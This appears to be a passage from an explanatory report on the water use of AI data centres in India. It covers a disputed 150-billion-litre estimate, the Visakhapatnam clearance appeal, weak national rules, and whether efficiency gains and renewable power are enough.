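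Before the summit, the government warned that AI data centres could put "severe stress on India's grid systems and groundwater capacity". The warning appeared in its annual Economic Survey, published days before the budget that included the tax holiday.

### A check on the water figures

Singh and colleagues write that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres of water per megawatt each year, and that India's data centres used 150 billion litres in 2025. At that rate, 150 billion litres would correspond to about 5.9 gigawatts of capacity, almost four times what they report for that year. The table shows how much water 1,500 megawatts running at full power would use at several rates.

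| Basis | Litres per megawatt a year | Litres per kilowatt-hour | India's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook's typical large AI centre | 2.8 million | 0.3 | 4 billion |
| Singapore's median | 19 million | 2.2 | 29 billion |
| Singh and colleagues' rate | 25.5 million | 2.9 | 38 billion |
| Singh and colleagues' total | 100 million | 11.4 | 150 billion |

The last row is implausible for cooling alone. Evaporating a litre of water removes nearly 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so each kilowatt-hour of heat needs about 1.5 litres, plus some to flush out salts. Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* cites an estimate by the research firm Rystad Energy that the world's data centres used 222 billion litres in 2025. India has about 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, so it is very unlikely to account for two-thirds of that water, even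 though it is hotter than most countries.

Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) attributes the 150 billion litres to Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm that counts far more capacity than the government does. One edition of the firm's *India Data Center* puts 2025 capacity at 3,310 megawatts, and a later edition puts it at 4,480. On the later count, 150 billion litres comes to about 33 million litres per megawatt, fairly close to Singh and colleagues' rate. Much of the mismatch therefore probably arose because other authors combined Mordor's water total with the government's capacity figure. It is unclear whether the total also includes other water, such as what power stations use.

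The date of the estimate is also uncertain. Systemiq dates the 150 billion litres to 2024, the BBC's *India's data centre boom confronts a looming water challenge* to 2025, and Das to 2026, although capacity was growing quickly over those years. All the forecasts that water use will rise to 358 billion litres by 2030 start from this weak figure.

A more credible range for the water used to cool India's data centres in 2025 is 4 to 38 billion litres. The campaign group NatConnect Foundation estimated 37.5 billion, according to The Hitavada's *AI, cloud boom raise water concerns* (2026). That would supply about 760,000 people at India's urban norm of 135 litres per person a day, but it is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the fresh water India withdraws each year, mostly for farming.

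The danger to water supplies is mainly local. Nearly a quarter of India's data centres are in Mumbai, and most of the rest are in other large cities that are already short of water. A few big sites could compete with households there for water. India does not require data centres to disclose their water use, so nobody can say how much they use now. DW reports that there is no official estimate even for the region around Delhi.

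### The dispute in Visakhapatnam

In October 2026 the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, asked the central government to respond to an appeal against a 512-megawatt data centre in Visakhapatnam. An Adani company is building it as part of Google's planned hub there. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, wants the tribunal to overturn the project's environmental clearance of 10 June, according to Thyagarajan's *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*.

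The site is just uphill from the Mudasarlova Reservoir, which supplies drinking water to the city. Rao argues that excavation could block seven streams that feed the reservoir, and that officials granted the clearance without an independent study of the water flows. He also says the site is 750 metres from a wildlife sanctuary, so the central government should have examined the project more strictly instead of leaving it to a state authority. The tribunal does not appear to have ruled on these allegations by early December.

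Rao also complains that officials did not properly consider how much water and electricity the centre would need. The centre would use about 1.4 billion litres of water a year at the playbook's rate, enough for 29,000 people, or 13 billion litres at Singh and colleagues' rate, enough for 265,000. The choice of cooling system could matter more to the city than the size of the building.

It is unclear where the cooling water will come from. Google's plans for the hub include renewable energy, but it is unclear how much of the hub's electricity this will supply, particularly at night. Building a centre could also damage the reservoir by blocking the streams that feed it, even if the centre used no water for cooling.

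### Indian rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues write that companies can build data centres in India without a comprehensive environmental assessment. In August 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior environment minister, told parliament that AI data centres with more than 20,000 square metres of floor space need environmental clearance, according to IANS's *AI Data Centres Need Green Nod* (2026). For these centres, officials consider the local supply of fresh water and the developer's recycling plans.

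India treats a data centre as an ordinary construction project, and many such projects can get environmental clearance without a full impact study. The government does not plan a separate category for data centres, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*. Floor space is a poor guide to a data centre's impact, because a hall full of AI chips can use many times as much power as an ordinary building of the same size.

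Other national rules are weak. MeitY's 2023 guidelines for green data centres set benchmarks for PUE, but companies face no penalty for missing them. MeitY circulated an unpublished draft of a national data-centre policy in August 2025, and industry comments suggest that the policy's main aim is to attract investment. State policies offer cheap land and electricity, and the few that mention sustainability make it optional. *India's AI Boom Is Heading For Water Reckoning* (Cheema and Kaleka, 2026) concludes that Indian law barely addresses the danger to the water table.

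Anshuman, TERI's director for water resources, wants officials to judge projects by what the whole river basin can support, according to Hindustan Times' *Water proximity must guide data centre projects* (2026). This would close a serious gap, because ten data centres with modest water needs could each pass a separate review yet together take more than the basin can replace.

Companies cannot build wherever they like, even though national rules are weak. Hsiao (2026), in *Indian states begins to tighten screws on data centers*, reports that the money reaching Indian projects had fallen sharply since June. He attributes this to questions from courts, residents and state governments about clearances, land, water and the grid, rather than to a lack of demand or capital. Companies might prefer clear national standards to the risk that a court stops a project after they have bought the land.

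### Whether efficiency and renewable power are enough

Speakers at a summit session argued that companies will save energy because it costs money, according to Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future*. They also promoted the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition for compressed models. The playbook cites UNESCO research that small, specialised models can cut energy use by up to 90 per cent, and a test in which limiting the power of chips cut their energy use by 12 to 15 per cent while making jobs take only 3 per cent longer.

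These savings reduce the energy used per answer, but total use can still rise if people ask for many more answers. Rystad expects the world's data centres to use 644 billion litres of water in 2030 without major efficiency gains. With aggressive water saving they would use 388 billion, still 75 per cent more than in 2025. India's preference for small models will also have little effect on Google's and Meta's data centres there, since these will mostly run the companies' global services.

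Renewable power reduces emissions, and solar panels use very little water, but matching supply to demand is difficult because data centres aim to be available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The playbook cites CtrlS, an Indian company whose 125-megawatt solar farm supplies 60 per cent of the energy for its 116-megawatt campus in Mumbai. A solar farm that size produces perhaps 25 to 30 megawatts on average over a year, so the 60 per cent figure can only be right if the campus runs at less than half its capacity. As the campus fills up, the farm will cover a smaller share, and CtrlS will need either more solar power and storage or more electricity from the grid, which still relies heavily on coal.

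Data-centre growth can therefore fit within India's limits if companies choose suitable sites and pay for enough clean power, but under voluntary principles they have little reason to do so when a worse site is cheaper. By contrast, Germany sets legal efficiency standards for data centres, the EU requires all but the smallest to report their energy and water use every year, and New York State imposed a moratorium on the largest in July 2026. In *The New York lesson*, Shruti Sharma argues that India should regulate now, while it is still building its data centres.

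India has more influence over companies before they build data centres than afterwards. The central government could make the tax holiday conditional on annual disclosure, and states could offer cheap land only to operators that cool with treated wastewater or use dry cooling where water is scarce. Some companies might build elsewhere, but disclosure costs very little compared with a data centre. It would also let residents of Visakhapatnam find out whether the new centre uses as much water as 29,000 people or as much as 265,000.
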